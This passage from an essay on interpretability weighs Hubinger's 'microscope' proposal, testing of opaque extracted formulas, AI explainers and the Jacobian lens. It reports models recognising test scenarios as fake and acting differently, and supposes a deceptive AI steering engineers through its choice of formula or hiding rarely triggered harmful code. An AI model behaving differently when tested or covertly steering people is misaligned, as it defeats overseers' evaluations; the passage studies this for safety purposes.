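In the original proposal, Hubinger allows for insights that guide actions automatically, with no person involved at that stage. The proposal therefore doesn't require people to understand what they take from a microscope for it to be safer than an agent, though some might assume this.

An engineer could design catalysts with the formula μ/t without knowing why it works. She would be relying on something opaque, just as she would if she asked an AI system for advice. But the formula is fixed, so it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It also has no goals and can't behave differently when somebody is testing it.

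In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's models sometimes internally represented a test scenario as fake. When they suppressed this internal activity, the models could show harmful tendencies they had not shown before. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about such a system than about a formula, which cannot detect that it is being tested.

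Testing can establish a lot about a formula that nobody understands. If the formula gives acceptable answers in all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of the same kind. That is enough for many purposes, but the figure doesn't apply to other kinds of cases, such as a new class of materials, and it doesn't rule out very rare failures. For example, the version of Massalin's sign program that goes wrong for one input in 4.3 billion would almost certainly pass this test.

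A formula's shortness provides some protection even if nobody understands the formula. Suppose a deceptive AI system gave the engineer the formula, and 1,000 formulas of the same length fitted the data equally well. By choosing among them, the system could exert about ten bits of influence, which is enough to favour one material over another but not enough to encode an elaborate plan. A long program allows much more influence. Olah imagines that complete interpretation would turn a network into readable code, and he compares its possible size to that of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Code of that length could easily contain a few lines that do harm only when a rare input occurs, and no practical amount of testing would be sure to trigger them. Somebody would therefore have to understand the code, or at least enough of it to know what each part can affect.

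Readable rules don't guarantee that people will notice mistakes, either. In the experiment on apartment prices, the researchers found the formula's flaw by reading it, while participants who could see the same formula still followed it. A safety procedure that depends on human understanding therefore needs people whose job is to look for errors, as well as people who use the rule.

A product without goals can still be dangerous. An accurate formula for the toxicity of chemicals would help a poisoner as much as a pharmacist. Engineers could also build an agent by connecting many extracted rules to machinery and letting the combined system choose actions to reach a target. Much of the safety of a microscope comes from keeping knowledge separate from action, and that separation lasts only as long as people maintain it.

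People can get much of the safety benefit by using what they extract from a model without understanding it, provided it is small, they can test it, and they stay within the range they tested. They need an explanation when they want to go outside that range, or when what they extracted is too large to test properly. Knowledge from a superhuman model would probably be most valuable in those same cases.

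### Using another AI system as the explainer

If concepts become too alien for people to work out unaided, AI systems might help. Hubinger suspects that interpretability falls at the end of Olah's curve only because Olah assumed a human overseer. An "amplified overseer", roughly a person working with AI assistants, might keep up with more capable models.

Relying on an explainer means trusting the explainer instead of the model. People who can't understand the model directly may be unable to tell a true explanation of it from one that is only plausible. An explainer capable enough to grasp alien concepts might itself be the kind of system that people wanted to avoid deploying, while a weaker, more trustworthy one might miss those concepts.

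People can check some of the claims in a machine's explanation without trusting it. If it includes a theorem, a proof checker can verify the proof. If the claim is that the model relies on some quantity, researchers can alter that quantity inside the model and see whether the predictions change as the claim implies. They can also test whether reading the explanation helps people predict what the model does in new cases, as Michie's standard for an ultra-strong learner requires. The experiment on circuit faults showed that ratings from other AI systems are a poor substitute.

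Checking that an explanation is complete is much harder than checking that it is true. An explainer could give ten true statements about a model and leave out an eleventh, and all ten would pass every test. This may not matter to someone who only wants a formula for catalysts, because the formula works or fails regardless of what else the model has learned. But a list of true statements isn't enough to be sure that a model contains nothing dangerous.

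The cheapest explainer would be the model itself, if people could simply ask it what it has learned. Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a language model's internal representations it is in a position to put into words. A small change to the model's activity at one layer affects which words it produces, both immediately and later on. They measured this effect over 1,000 texts and averaged it, so that what remained was the general tendency of an internal state to lead to a word, and not its role in one particular text. In symbols,

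J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W · norm(J h)

where h is the list of values at the layer in question, h_final is the list at the last layer, norm rescales the values, and W is the table that the model uses to turn its final values into a score for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The highest scores give a short list of words that the state disposes the model to produce at some point. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for the table of derivatives J.

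Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that such combinations can express. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't depend on the J-space either.

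A model asked to explain what it knows will probably be able to readily put into words only a small part of what goes on inside it. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified a protein's biological function from its raw sequence. That conclusion is useful, but a biologist would also want to know which features of the sequence led to it, and that processing may well be outside the J-space. Goodfire found the role of fragment length with other tools, so knowledge that a model can't readily report may still be recoverable.

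The lens's output is mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some longer phrases, but its results are always words that people already use. A concept that nobody has a word for might not appear at all. If it did, it would appear as a handful of related words, and a reader could easily mistake it for one of them.
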